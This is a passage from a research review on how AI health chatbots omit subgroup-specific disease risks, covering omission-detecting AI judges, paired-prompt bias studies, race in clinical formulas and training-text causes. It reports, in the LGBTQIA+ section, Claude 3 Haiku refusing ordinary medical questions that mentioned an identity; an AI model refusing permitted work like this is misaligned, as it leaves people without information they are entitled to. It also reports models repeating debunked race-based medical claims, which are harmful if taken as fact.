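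Fox and colleagues explain the gap by the fact that a judge can compare an invented drug dose with the transcript, while a missing allergy leaves no text to compare. The weakness may be specific to AI judges, since physicians who reviewed drafted messages in another study caught roughly a quarter to a third of omissions and a similar share of factual errors.

The AI judge did better at detecting omissions when it was given a list of facts from the transcript and checked whether each one was in the note, instead of being asked the open question "is anything missing?" Telling it to look for omissions, asking it eight times and having software optimise the prompt did not solve the problem. These changes mostly made the judge more or less likely to report an omission, whether or not anything was missing.

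| Method | Flagged when a fact was missing | Flagged when the note was correct |
|---|---|---|
| One yes/no question about accuracy and completeness | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| A score from 0 to 10, combined over eight attempts | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate check of each fact, with a flag if a critical one is absent | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt to list and check the facts, with extra room to reason | 36.9% | 6.2% |

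The yes/no judge appears to catch the most omissions, but it also flagged almost a third of the correct notes. The two methods based on named facts were much better at distinguishing notes with omissions from correct ones, but they still missed most omissions.

The list of facts accounted for only part of the improvement. On a smaller set of notes, a judge that gave one overall score put the pair in the right order 57% of the time. Adding the list to its prompt, while still asking for one overall score, raised this to 63%. A judge that marked each fact "present" or "absent" reached 79%.

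Averaging those verdicts made them much less useful for detecting flawed notes. Correct notes covered 95.3% of their facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%, because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes an average. At the same false-alarm rate, a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% of the flawed notes, while a rule that flagged any missing critical fact caught 20.6%. Average recall has the same weakness in a test of health answers, because one missing cancer makes little difference to the score on a long checklist.

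Checking whether an answer includes the expected facts also doesn't catch false statements. An answer can mention stomach cancer but give the wrong advice about it, so a test needs a separate check for accuracy.

### Learning what matters from doctors' summaries

Lin and colleagues built OmitEHR to check AI-written summaries of hospital stays for omissions. They trained a model on past hospital records and the summaries clinicians had written from them, to predict which sentences in a new record a clinician would have covered. A language model then checked whether the AI-written summary covered the 100 sentences this model ranked highest.

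Two clinicians reviewed the top ten suspected omissions for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary, compared with 3.32 when a general language model was used to judge importance. When both clinicians had to agree, the averages fell to 2.84 and 0.68.

Past decisions by clinicians were therefore a better guide to importance than a language model's own judgement, at least for these summaries. But the two clinicians agreed on only about half of the omissions that either of them confirmed, so a count of omissions depends heavily on who decides what matters. The study also could not measure how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because the clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences per hospital stay.

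Training a model on doctors' notes to judge what is important would be risky for subgroup-specific diseases. If doctors seldom discussed stomach cancer with Korean American patients, the model would learn that it was unimportant. Registry data would be a safer starting point because they record who gets a disease, whether or not doctors mention it.

### Health questions with no source text

A summary can leave out only what is in its source, such as a consultation transcript or hospital record, but an open question like "What health problems should I worry about as a Korean American?" has no source document. Methods that extract a list of facts from a source therefore can't be used unchanged, and detection rates from clinical notes don't show how well an AI judge would detect omissions in answers to open questions.

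An AI judge's own knowledge is a weak substitute for a reference answer when identifying missing content. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) used several small models to look for harmful omissions in chatbots' answers to mental-health questions, without a reference answer. The paper did not measure whether the judges identified the same omissions, but they agreed little on simpler questions, such as whether an answer advised the patient to see a doctor (average kappa 0.12). On one set of answers, two judges' ratings led to opposite conclusions about how a patient's writing style affected that advice.

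Newer judges may agree more often. Liu and colleagues recommend using several judges and publishing how well they agree. This is sensible but not sufficient, because the judges can all miss the same omission, such as stomach cancer, and still agree perfectly. A model that leaves a disease out of its answers could also leave it out of a checklist.

Named checks can also be used to score answers for missing subgroup-specific diseases. Once researchers have a checklist drawn from registry data and screening guidelines, the judge only has to check whether the answer mentions stomach cancer, rather than decide which diseases a Korean American should hear about. This is much easier, and a person can verify the result by reading the answer.

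### How to test for subgroup omissions

In a sound test, clinicians and epidemiologists would write a checklist of diseases for each subgroup before anyone read the answers. They could, for example, include a disease if it is at least twice as common in the subgroup as in a stated comparison group and its absolute risk exceeds a set minimum. For each disease, they would record the source of the rate, the years it covers and what a person could do in response. The checklist should also include common conditions such as diabetes, so that an answer can't score well while leaving them out.

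The researchers would then ask three versions of the same question, naming the subgroup, the broad category or no group, and state the person's age and sex in each. A hundred answers per version would be enough to reveal a large difference, but they would need about 400 per version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in mentions from 50% to 60%.

A scorer would record where in the answer each disease appears, if at all, and mark separately whether the advice about it is right. Zhang and colleagues similarly separated errors from omissions in their cancer study, which had 17,688 patient-specific criteria. It would also help to check for a few diseases that are not unusually common in the subgroup. If a model mentions stomach cancer just as often for low-risk groups, it may be listing every cancer it can instead of responding to the subgroup label.

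An AI judge could do most of this scoring, but the researchers would have to measure its errors. They could have people score a sample of the same answers and, as Fox and colleagues did, remove a disease from some answers to check whether the judge marks it as missing. Even a small error rate matters when mentions are rare. Suppose a model mentions liver cancer in 2% of its answers. A judge that detects 95% of real mentions but wrongly reports one in 3% of the answers that have none would report mentions in 4.8% of all answers, more than double the true rate.

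Researchers should report recall for each disease in each subgroup, with the margin of error, before giving any average. When there is too little research on a subgroup to support a checklist, as with heart disease in Burmese Americans, they should report that they could not score the answers. Scoring those answers against a short checklist would make them look more complete than anyone can show them to be.

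## Other patient groups, and when group identity should change the answer

A test for subgroup omissions asks the same question with and without the subgroup's name. Researchers have run such paired tests for other identities, including sexual orientation, sex, race and country. None of these tests covered diseases specific to Asian American subgroups, but they show what can go wrong when a prompt names a group. For one test, researchers sorted the questions beforehand by whether naming the group should change the answer.

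### Paired questions about LGBTQIA+ health

Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues (2025) worked with specialists in LGBTQIA+ health to write 38 prompts for *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*. Of these, 21 mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity, and 17 were matching versions without it. Four of the 21 had no realistic match. Some prompts were one-line questions, and others were invented clinical notes that ended with a question.

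The researchers sorted the scenarios by whether the identity should affect care and whether doctors have a history of bias in that situation.

| Should identity affect care? | History of medical bias? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Whether a lesbian woman needs a Pap test |
| Possibly | Yes | Treating hair loss in a trans woman |
| Yes | Yes | Preventing infection in a bisexual man after sex without a condom |
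| No | No | A gay man with a runny nose and a cough |

Women who have sex with women can get HPV, so the screening advice for them is the same as for other women. The Pap test is in the first row because of an old misconception that they cannot get the virus.

The researchers tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o and a version of GPT-4 that Stanford runs for its medical staff, all as they stood in May 2024. Medically trained reviewers, who did not know which model had written each answer, judged 43–62% of the answers inappropriate when the prompt mentioned an identity and 47–65% when it did not. The models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current chatbots. The comparison is also coarse, because each model answered each prompt only once and a single answer moves a model's rate by five or six percentage points.

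Error rates were similar with and without an identity term in the prompt, but the errors differed. Without one, the models tended to misstate screening guidelines. When the prompt included one, some answers made no sense, such as advising a trans man to freeze sperm before starting testosterone, and others left out care that the identity made relevant.

The clearest omission was doxycycline, an antibiotic that some people take after sex to prevent bacterial infections. One scenario described a bisexual man who had had sex with a woman without a condom the day before. The evidence that doxycycline prevents these infections comes from gay and bisexual men and trans women, so his bisexuality was a reason to bring it up. No model mentioned it, whether the scenario was written as a one-line question or a clinical note. The CDC published its guideline on this use in 2024, the year of the test,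 so the models may have had little text about it to learn from. Naming the man's identity was not enough to get doxycycline into the answers, much as naming Korean Americans did not put stomach cancer among GPT-3.5's headings.

Omissions were probably more common than the rates suggest, because the reviewers marked an incomplete answer as inappropriate only if the gap made it misleading. Otherwise they just gave it a lower usefulness score.

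Naming an identity could also distort an answer. For the man with a runny nose and a cough, Claude 3 Haiku cited his "history of multiple male sexual partners" as a reason to consider COVID-19, and suggested checking for sexually transmitted infections that did not fit his symptoms. It did neither when the note left out his partners. Other details could distort answers too. When a note mentioned a patient's interest in a cardiology career, GPT-4o gave this as a reason for a heart test. When a note described a visit as a sports physical, the answers focused on athletic fitness and neglected the patient's sexual health.

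Chang and colleagues call this over-anchoring, and it was strongest for whatever the prompt mentioned first. It could also affect questions about ethnic subgroups, and might be one reason GPT-3.5 listed fewer conditions for Hmong Americans than for Asian Americans.

Claude 3 Haiku also declined to answer 3 of the 21 prompts that mentioned an identity, which left out all the information the person needed. It answered all 17 prompts that did not mention one.

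### Ethnicity, income and country

*Dr. Bias*, by Kondrup and Imouza (2025), compared how readable a model's advice was for different patients. They created 84 patient profiles from four age groups, three sexes and seven ethnic groups, and collected 500 answers per profile from Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. They scored the 42,000 answers for Flesch reading ease, which is based on word and sentence length and is higher for easier text. The average was 5.9 for male profiles, 4.8 for female profiles and −3.5 for intersex profiles. Among ethnic groups, American Indian and Alaska Native profiles had the lowest scores in every medical category.

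Plain English usually scores above 60, so these scores would make all the advice nearly unreadable. They are probably this low because the formula treats a bulleted list without full stops as one very long sentence. If so, part of the gap between groups may come from how often the model used lists. The study did not examine medical content, so it is unknown whether the longer, harder answers contained more useful information or only more words.

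Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, from the past year or so, in *Same child, different risk*. They asked seven chatbots about childhood obesity, repeating each of 78 prompts three times. Some prompts described two ten-year-olds who differed only in race, income or another characteristic, and asked which had the higher risk. The researchers made each comparison on six topics, such as diet and sleep. The table shows on how many of the six topics a model rated the minority child's risk higher than the White child's when both had the same risk factor.

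| Model | Black child | Latino child | Asian child |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Qwen-3.5 Plus | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Grok-4.1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3 Instant) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

ChatGPT rated the Black and White children's risks as equal for all six topics. The other models mostly chose the Black child, which matches US surveys that find more obesity among Black and Latino children than among White children. But the prompts said that "all other conditions are equal", and much of the gap between groups comes from conditions such as family income and access to food. Either answer is defensible, depending on how literally one reads that phrase.

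The models disagreed most about Asian children. One reason may be that "obesity risk" can mean either the chance of becoming obese or the harm from a given weight, and Asian populations tend to develop diabetes at lower weights. The study did not split "Asian" into subgroups.

Wang and colleagues also asked models about a child without giving the child's race, sex or income. Depending on the model, only 0–22% of the answers mentioned that risk varies between groups, so recent models still gave general answers by default, at least on this subject. This may be reasonable, because a parent who has not mentioned the child's background gains little from a list of group differences.

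Country is a simpler case because the right answer varies with national guidelines. In *Dr. LLM Will See You Now*, Zeng, Steinke and colleagues (2025) submitted 54 invented cases about bowel cancer screening to ChatGPT-4.5 from four countries. They compared its advice with local guidelines or, where those had gaps, with local surgeons' opinions.

| Country | Fully correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
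|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 34 (63.0%) | 15 | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 30 (55.6%) | 17 | 7 |
| Canada | 27 (50.0%) | 23 | 4 |
| Romania | 22 (40.7%) | 32 | 0 |

Romania had the fewest fully correct answers but no incorrect ones. "Partly correct" included answers that left out key details as well as those with small mistakes, so some of Romania's shortfall may have come from omissions. The Italian and Romanian guidelines had gaps, so those scores depend more on the judgment of the surgeons who graded the answers. Still, ChatGPT gave fully correct advice in only about half of the cases overall, although most of the relevant rules are written down.

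### When researchers count every difference as bias

Most published studies on this subject are about bias. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 24 studies published up to July 2024 and reported that 22 had found bias, including 10 of the 11 that examined race or ethnicity. These counts look too high, because the review's table shows that two of the 11 found no significant racial or ethnic bias and a third found none in diagnosis. The researchers also warn that journals are less likely to publish studies that find nothing.

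Omar and colleagues' definition of bias is a larger problem. They define it as systematic variation in a model's output by characteristics such as gender, race or age. By that definition, a model would be biased if it mentioned cervical cancer more often to Hmong women than to other women, or if it told people in Canada and Romania about their own countries' screening programmes. Many of the differences in the reviewed studies were plainly harmful, but the definition does not distinguish those from differences that patients need.

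### A breast cancer formula without race

Treating everyone alike can also harm patients, and the best measurements of this come from medical formulas rather than language models. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* (Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines a formula that estimates a woman's six-year risk of advanced breast cancer. Doctors can use the result to decide how often she should have a mammogram and whether she needs additional scans. The researchers removed race and ethnicity from the formula and compared its predictions with what happened to 931,186 women.

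They divided the expected number of cancers by the observed number. A ratio of 1 means the formula was right on average, and a ratio below 1 means it underestimated the risk. These are the yearly figures for women who had a mammogram every year:

| Group | Predicted without race | Observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.051% | 0.083% | 0.61 |
| Hispanic | 0.040% | 0.041% | 0.97 |
| White | 0.044% | 0.040% | 1.08 |
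| Asian | 0.039% | 0.030% | 1.28 |

Without race, the formula predicted about 40% too few advanced cancers among Black women and overestimated the risk for Asian women. Adding race brought the ratio of predicted to observed cancers to exactly 1.00 in every group, probably because the researchers fitted and checked the formula on the same women, so it would do somewhat less well on new patients. Among women screened every two years, the errors without race were smaller. The ratios were 0.74 for Black women and 1.10 for Asian women, and the overestimate for Asian women could be due to chance.

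These errors would affect who gets extra screening. Among Black women who developed advanced cancer, the formula had put 75.3% in the intermediate- or high-risk categories when it included race, but only 47.5% when it did not. However, including race also raised the share of all Black women in those categories from 24.1% to 58.5%. Most of the women in those categories would never develop advanced cancer, and extra scans for them would lead to false alarms and unnecessary biopsies.

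The trade-off is reversed for Asian women. The formula with race flagged 6.1% of those who developed advanced cancer, while the formula without race flagged 16.7%. Adding race made the average prediction for Asian women more accurate, but it would have left more of the women who got advanced cancer without extra screening. Kerlikowske and colleagues favour including race because advanced cancer is much more common among Black women. That choice is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about which mistakes matter most as well as on the data.

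Removing race badly distorted the level of risk the formula gave each group, but a common overall measure of accuracy would not have shown this because the formula's ranking of women hardly changed. That measure is how often the formula gives a higher risk to a randomly picked woman who got advanced cancer than to a randomly picked woman who did not. It was 68.2% with race and 67.7% without it.

The formula also treats "Asian" as a single group, so it could still be wrong for some of its subgroups. Only 72 Asian women in the yearly group developed advanced cancer, too few to check its accuracy for Filipina, Korean and Vietnamese women separately.

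### A diabetes threshold that "Asian" hides

Body mass index (BMI) is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. Doctors usually define obesity as a BMI of 30 or more, a cutoff based on studies of White people. *Ethnicity-specific BMI cutoffs for obesity based on type 2 diabetes risk* (Caleyachetty, Barber and colleagues, 2021) used the health records of 1.47 million adults in England to find the BMI at which other ethnic groups had the same risk of developing type 2 diabetes as White people with a BMI of 30.

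| Group | Equivalent BMI | Weight at a height of 1.70 m |
|---|---|---|
| White | 30.0 | 87 kg |
| Black | 28.1 | 81 kg |
| Chinese | 26.9 | 78 kg |
| Arab | 26.6 | 77 kg |
| South Asian | 23.9 | 69 kg |

The gap between the South Asian and Chinese figures is as large as the gap between the Chinese and White figures. At the time of the study, the World Health Organization (WHO) and England's guideline body recommended acting at a BMI of 27.5 for both South Asian and Chinese people. That threshold was close to right for Chinese people but far too high for South Asians. The WHO had based it on measurements of body fat in China, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and Thailand, none of which is in South Asia. *Update on Obesity and Its Relationship to Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* (Ahmad, Wasan and colleagues, 2026) still gives one pair of WHO cutoffs for all Asians, 23 for increased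 risk and 27.5 for high risk.

The category "Black" also combines groups that differ in diabetes risk. Caleyachetty and colleagues found that Black Caribbean people reached the same diabetes risk as White people at a lower BMI, but Black African people did not.

Diabetes belongs on a general list for every group, so an answer that mentions it can still be incomplete. If an answer says that diabetes is linked to obesity, an Indian American who is 1.70 metres tall and weighs 72 kilograms could calculate a BMI of 25 and conclude that the warning does not apply. A checklist that records only whether an answer mentions diabetes would count that answer as complete.

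The thresholds apply to diabetes, not to heart disease or early death, and are based on people living in England. A smaller London study put the South Asian figure at 25.2, so the exact number is uncertain. The thresholds also don't translate directly into advice about losing weight. Caleyachetty and colleagues calculated that South Asians with a BMI of 19.2 have the same diabetes risk as White people at 25, the usual cutoff for being overweight. A BMI of 19.2 is barely above the underweight range, so it would be a mistake to tell such a person to lose weight, and an earlier blood sugar test would make more sense.

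### Race-based medicine

The strongest reason for caution is that medicine has often been wrong about group differences, and language models have learned from medical texts. In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude nine questions about race and medicine, five times each. Every model repeated a debunked claim at least once. All of them said that Black and White people's skin differs in thickness, which is false, but they all rejected an older racist claim about brain size.

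Two of the questions show how the wording of a prompt affects such errors. One was about kidney function, which doctors estimate from a blood test. Older formulas gave Black patients a higher estimate from the same result, which made their kidneys look healthier and could delay treatment. ChatGPT and GPT-4 sometimes recommended using race in the calculation, whether or not the question mentioned it. The other question was about lung capacity. The models gave outdated race-based answers when asked about a Black man or woman, but none brought up race when the question didn't mention it. In one answer, GPT-4 put normal values 10–15% lower for Black people.

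In the lung question, naming the group introduced the false statement. This is a risk of disaggregated prompting, because naming a subgroup may elicit both a relevant disease and outdated claims the model has learned about that subgroup.

These models are long out of date, but the problem continued in later ones. In *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 predict outcomes from real patient cases. The models predicted longer hospital stays, higher costs and better survival for White patients. Chang and colleagues found that models from May 2024 still gave answers defending the use of race in estimating kidney function. None of these studies tested the models that people use in late 2026, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains.

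It is consistent to remove race from the old kidney formulas and keep it in the breast cancer formula, because they used it differently. People defended the kidney adjustment with a claim about Black people's muscle mass that did not hold up, and the adjustment made sick patients look well. The reason to keep race in the breast cancer formula is that Black women in the yearly screening group had advanced cancer about twice as often as White women, whatever the cause of the difference. Leaving race out underestimated the risk for high-risk women.

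### Ethnicity as a marker of risk

Doctors may know that a disease is more common in a group without knowing why. Down, Barlow and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Ethnic Inequalities in Cancer Diagnosis in UK Primary Care*, describe ethnicity as a risk marker rather than a risk factor, meaning that it is associated with causes of disease but is not itself a cause. One of those causes is poverty. In England, 78% of Black residents and 68% of Asian residents live in the more deprived half of local areas, compared with 47% of White residents. People in deprived areas are more likely to get cancer and to die of it. Researchers have trouble separating the effect of poverty from the effects of other factors associated with ethnicity.

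The review found that in the UK, White people have the highest rates of most cancers, but Asian people have higher rates of liver, gallbladder and thyroid cancer, and Black people have higher rates of stomach and prostate cancer, among others. Down and colleagues nevertheless concluded there is too little evidence to change diagnostic guidelines or care based on ethnicity alone. They warned doctors against explaining away an unusual test result by a patient's ethnicity, because this could worsen inequalities.

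This conclusion would be a good objection to a chatbot that told a British Vietnamese man to get liver scans because of his ancestry, but a much weaker one to a chatbot that told him liver cancer is more common among Vietnamese people and suggested a hepatitis B test. The review is mainly about how family doctors investigate possible cancer, and it does not consider what to tell healthy people who ask about their risks. The cancer rates it reports are also for broad categories. The English census counts Vietnamese, Korean and Hmong people under "Other Asian", so the review could not assess the kind of subgroup difference that American registries have found.

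The word "alone" matters too. In the US guidance on liver scans, ancestry only adjusts a decision that rests on a hepatitis B infection.

### Factual and value-based differences

Disagreements about group differences can be about facts or values. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, that separates the two. It has eight scenarios with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each.

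Four of the benchmark's scenarios are factual. One is about which religious groups could more reasonably claim asylum from a particular country, and another is about when US law lets an employer treat groups differently. A shop with a no-headwear rule, for example, may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. The other four depend on values, such as whether some people should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party. Someone with different values can reject the benchmark's answer to the war bonnet question without making a factual mistake.

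The researchers set aside a third type of question, which does not specify whether the answer should describe the world as it is or as it should be. The comparisons in the childhood obesity study have a similar flaw. "Which child has a higher risk?" could be about national statistics or about whether race by itself raises a child's risk of obesity, and the right answer depends on which is meant.

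In each scenario, half of the questions call for treating the groups differently and half call for treating them the same. Difference awareness is the share of the first half in which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness measures whether the model differentiates between the groups only when it should. It is the number of correctly identified differences divided by that number plus the number of times the model picked a group when it should have treated both the same.

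Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of 1,000 questions where the groups differ, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of 1,000 questions where they don't.

difference awareness = 600 / 1,000 = 0.60

contextual awareness = 600 / (600 + 200) = 0.75

Both measures are necessary. A model that always answered "no difference" would score 0 for difference awareness. A model that found every real difference but also reported one in all the remaining questions, where none existed, would score 1 for difference awareness but only 0.5 for contextual awareness. In health, the second model would be like a chatbot that correctly warns Korean Americans about stomach cancer but gives the same warning to every group it is asked about.

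The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, had scored 0.95 or higher on earlier fairness tests but rarely reached 0.75 on either of the new measures. The earlier tests could not have revealed the problem. A model that ignored group differences could pass 32 of the 37 fairness benchmarks the researchers reviewed. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

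### Why some attempts to reduce bias backfire

One simple way to reduce bias is to add an instruction to the prompt, such as "Please ensure your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes." The researchers tried four such instructions on three of the larger models, and difference awareness fell in nearly every case. The drop was largest on the value-based questions, but some models also gave wrong answers to factual questions they had previously answered correctly. For example, one model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but when told to be fair, it answered that neither men nor women were.

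The instruction backfires because it does not distinguish a stereotype from a fact about a group. The simplest way to obey it is to treat everyone the same, which gives the right answer only when the groups do not differ. One of the four instructions went further and described taking any protected characteristic into account as illegal.

A health chatbot with a similar instruction might tell a Hmong woman that her risk of cervical cancer does not depend on her ethnicity. This is an extrapolation, because the benchmark leaves out medical differences and uses multiple-choice questions rather than asking for an open-ended list of risks. But developers who add such an instruction to prevent stereotyping should check that it does not also remove correct information about subgroups.

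Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences between groups raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness, because the models also identified differences that did not exist. A single instruction is unlikely to make a model recognize when group identity matters, and researchers have since tried splitting the task into two stages. For factual questions, the benchmark's researchers suggest letting the model look up reliable sources before it answers. That seems the better approach for disease rates, since they are published.

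### What the answer should change

When group identity is relevant, it sometimes changes the advice about a disease instead of adding diseases to the list. For an Indian American, a good answer still lists diabetes but suggests considering a blood test at a lower weight. For a Hmong woman, a good answer gives a stronger reason to have the usual Pap test.

In each case, the group matters because it provides information the model lacks, so it should matter less once the person supplies something more direct. If a Vietnamese American says he has chronic hepatitis B, that diagnosis is better evidence about his liver than his ancestry is. Similarly, Chang and colleagues say that doctors should ask about a patient's anatomy and sexual practices instead of reserving certain tests for gay men, because other people may need the same tests.

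If a person mentions only their group, a chatbot can ask a follow-up question, such as where they were born or whether they have ever had a hepatitis B test. If it answers straight away, it can still name the disease and say what the person's own risk depends on. For example, "Stomach cancer is more common among Korean Americans, especially those born in Korea, so ask your doctor about an *H. pylori* test" is accurate and useful. The registry data behind that answer do not establish a genetic cause, so they do not support saying "Koreans are genetically prone to stomach cancer."

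## Why models favour general answers: evidence from training text and model behaviour

A model will tell a Korean American about stomach cancer only if it has learned that the group and the disease are connected and uses that connection when answering a broad question about health risks. Training text may seldom mention the subgroup and the disease together, or may report the finding without naming the subgroup. Even if the model has learned the connection, it may list more common conditions instead.

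Researchers have studied all of these possible causes, but nobody has tested whether they explain the cancers missing from GPT-3.5's answers about Asian Americans. The evidence comes from other models and often from other topics.

### How often training text links diseases to groups

*Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) counted how often words for a racial group or a gender appeared near mentions of 18 diseases in RedPajama. RedPajama is a collection of web pages, books, scientific papers and other text that imitates the training data of Meta's first LLaMA model. The main analysis covered the 50 words on each side of a disease's name.

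The sentences "Hepatitis B is common among Asian Americans" and "Hepatitis B is rare among Asian Americans" would each add one to the count for hepatitis B and "Asian", because the software only checks which words are close together.

A racial term appeared in the window for 8.23% of disease mentions, compared with 43.27% for gender terms. Both percentages are approximate because the printed counts imply different totals for each. Asian terms made up 5.58% of the racial terms, close to the Asian share of the US population. Multiplying 8.23% by 5.58% suggests that roughly one disease mention in 220 had an Asian term nearby. A model trained on this text would mostly learn about diseases from passages that name no ethnic group, which may be why its answers are general by default.

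However, the counts did not predict model output well. Hansen and colleagues compared them with the patients GPT-4 described when asked to invent a case of each disease. Relative to real cases, Asian terms were slightly overrepresented near hepatitis B in the text, but Asian patients were heavily overrepresented among those GPT-4 invented. Asian terms were underrepresented near tuberculosis, yet GPT-4 invented a fairly high share of Asian patients with the disease. The researchers suggest that a model may learn a strong association from a small amount of text. If so, a few clear passages might be enough for a model to link Hmong women with cervical cancer, and the rarity of such passages would not by itself explain why models leave the disease out.

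In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) found the same exaggerated link between hepatitis B and Asian patients in OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They also located some of the internal values that carry a patient's race, and could change the race of some of the invented patients by replacing those values while the model was writing. This model does connect groups with diseases, at least for a pair as widely discussed as this one. GPT-3.5's lists fit that pattern, since hepatitis B appeared for nearly every Asian American group while specific cancers rarely had their own heading.

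In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often 89 diseases were mentioned alongside six racial and ethnic groups in The Pile, another large collection of English text. White was the most frequent group for 87 of the 89 diseases. They then tested models trained only on The Pile, so they could compare the output with the exact training text. They measured the probability each model assigned to sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America" and ranked the groups for each disease. Suitable national prevalence figures existed for only 15 of the diseases.

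For models trained on The Pile, Kendall's tau between the models' rankings and real prevalence was near zero at every model size. For models trained on other text, including Llama 3, it never exceeded 0.35. The Pile models' rankings usually matched the word counts somewhat better than they matched real prevalence, but the top-ranked group often differed from the one with the highest count.

The test may understate what the models had learned, because the example sentence is about who most patients are, while the prevalence figures are rates within each group. White people are a majority of the US population, so "patients are usually White" can be true of a disease that has a higher rate among Indigenous people.

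Neither study used a category finer than "Asian", so their results cannot show whether training text contains too little about stomach cancer in Korean Americans. Researchers could use the same method to count how often "Hmong" appears near "cervical cancer" in either collection.

Later work supports the link between training text and performance. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *How does my language model understand clinical text?*, found that models handled clinical terms better when those terms were more frequent in training text. *Literature Asymmetry between Efficacy and Limits in Drug Knowledge and Language Models* (2026) tested small models on which conditions a drug treats and which conditions make it unsafe. Granite-3.1-8B correctly answered 58.7% of the questions about what a drug treats but only 12.8% of those about what makes it unsafe, partly because it often declined to answer.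 Medical text seldom names the conditions that make a drug unsafe. If general health articles seldom name stomach cancer as a concern for Korean Americans, models could have a similar gap in their answers about that risk.

Developers' own tests may also do little to expose general answers. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that about 89% of the questions in health benchmarks specified neither a child nor an older adult. This figure covers age, not ethnicity, but a model can score well on such questions without adapting its answers much to the person asking.

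### How a finding can lose its subgroup

Suppose a registry paper reports that cervical cancer was three times as common in Hmong women as in Asian and Pacific Islander women combined. A summary that drops "in Hmong women" might read "Cervical cancer is a concern for Asian women" or simply "Regular screening prevents cervical cancer". The first is misleading, and even the second, which is true, would give a Hmong woman no particular reason to book a test. A model trained on such summaries would not learn the link between the disease and her group. A chatbot that searches the web could also find the paper but leave Hmong women out of its summary.

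Models do tend to broaden research findings. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes:

- replacing a statement about a limited number of people with one about a whole category, such as "patients benefit"
- moving a result from the past tense to the present
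- turning a finding into a recommendation

Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries contained one, first with a plain request for a summary and then with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
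| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

After subtracting the original 20, the paper's main result is that LLaMA 3.3, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek overgeneralized in 26–73% of cases. Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for all three, especially DeepSeek. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception. The researchers did not establish why the instruction backfired.

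A text can be shortened without broadening its conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

But the study did not measure how often summaries drop the name of a population. It counted one ChatGPT-4o summary about women with a history of gestational diabetes as an overgeneralization because the summary changed the tense, even though it kept that description of the women. By the same rule, "Hmong women have a high rate of cervical cancer" would count as an overgeneralization, even though a Hmong woman needs that information. The results show that models often remove limits on a finding, but it is an inference that these limits include the subgroup's name.

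At least one newer model has a similar tendency. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked people and two models which wording would best report a treatment result. ChatGPT-5 chose the unqualified "XYZ is an effective treatment" in 52% of its answers, while only 6% of the people chose it. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered more like the people and mostly chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment".

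### Less variation than among people

Models also tend to give similar answers each time they describe a group. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared the answers of 3,200 people with those of four models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, across 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. People described, for example, what it is like to belong to their group in the United States or what they thought about immigration. The researchers then told each model to answer as a member of that group and collected 100 answers per question.

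On nearly every measure, and for nearly every identity, the models' answers were less diverse than the people's. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, such as points on a political scale, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 usually covered only three. Raising the temperature to 1.4 did not solve this, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense and its answers still varied less in meaning than the human ones.

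Wang and colleagues argue that training causes this flattening because it rewards the most likely text. That explanation is incomplete. The usual training penalty, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose that 90% of texts continue a sentence about Korean Americans' health risks with "diabetes" and 10% with "stomach cancer". These are the average penalties for two models:

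probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10: −(0.9 × ln 0.90 + 0.1 × ln 0.10) = 0.33

probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01: −(0.9 × ln 0.99 + 0.1 × ln 0.01) = 0.47

The model that nearly ignores stomach cancer has the higher penalty, so cross-entropy favours keeping the rarer answer at its true frequency.

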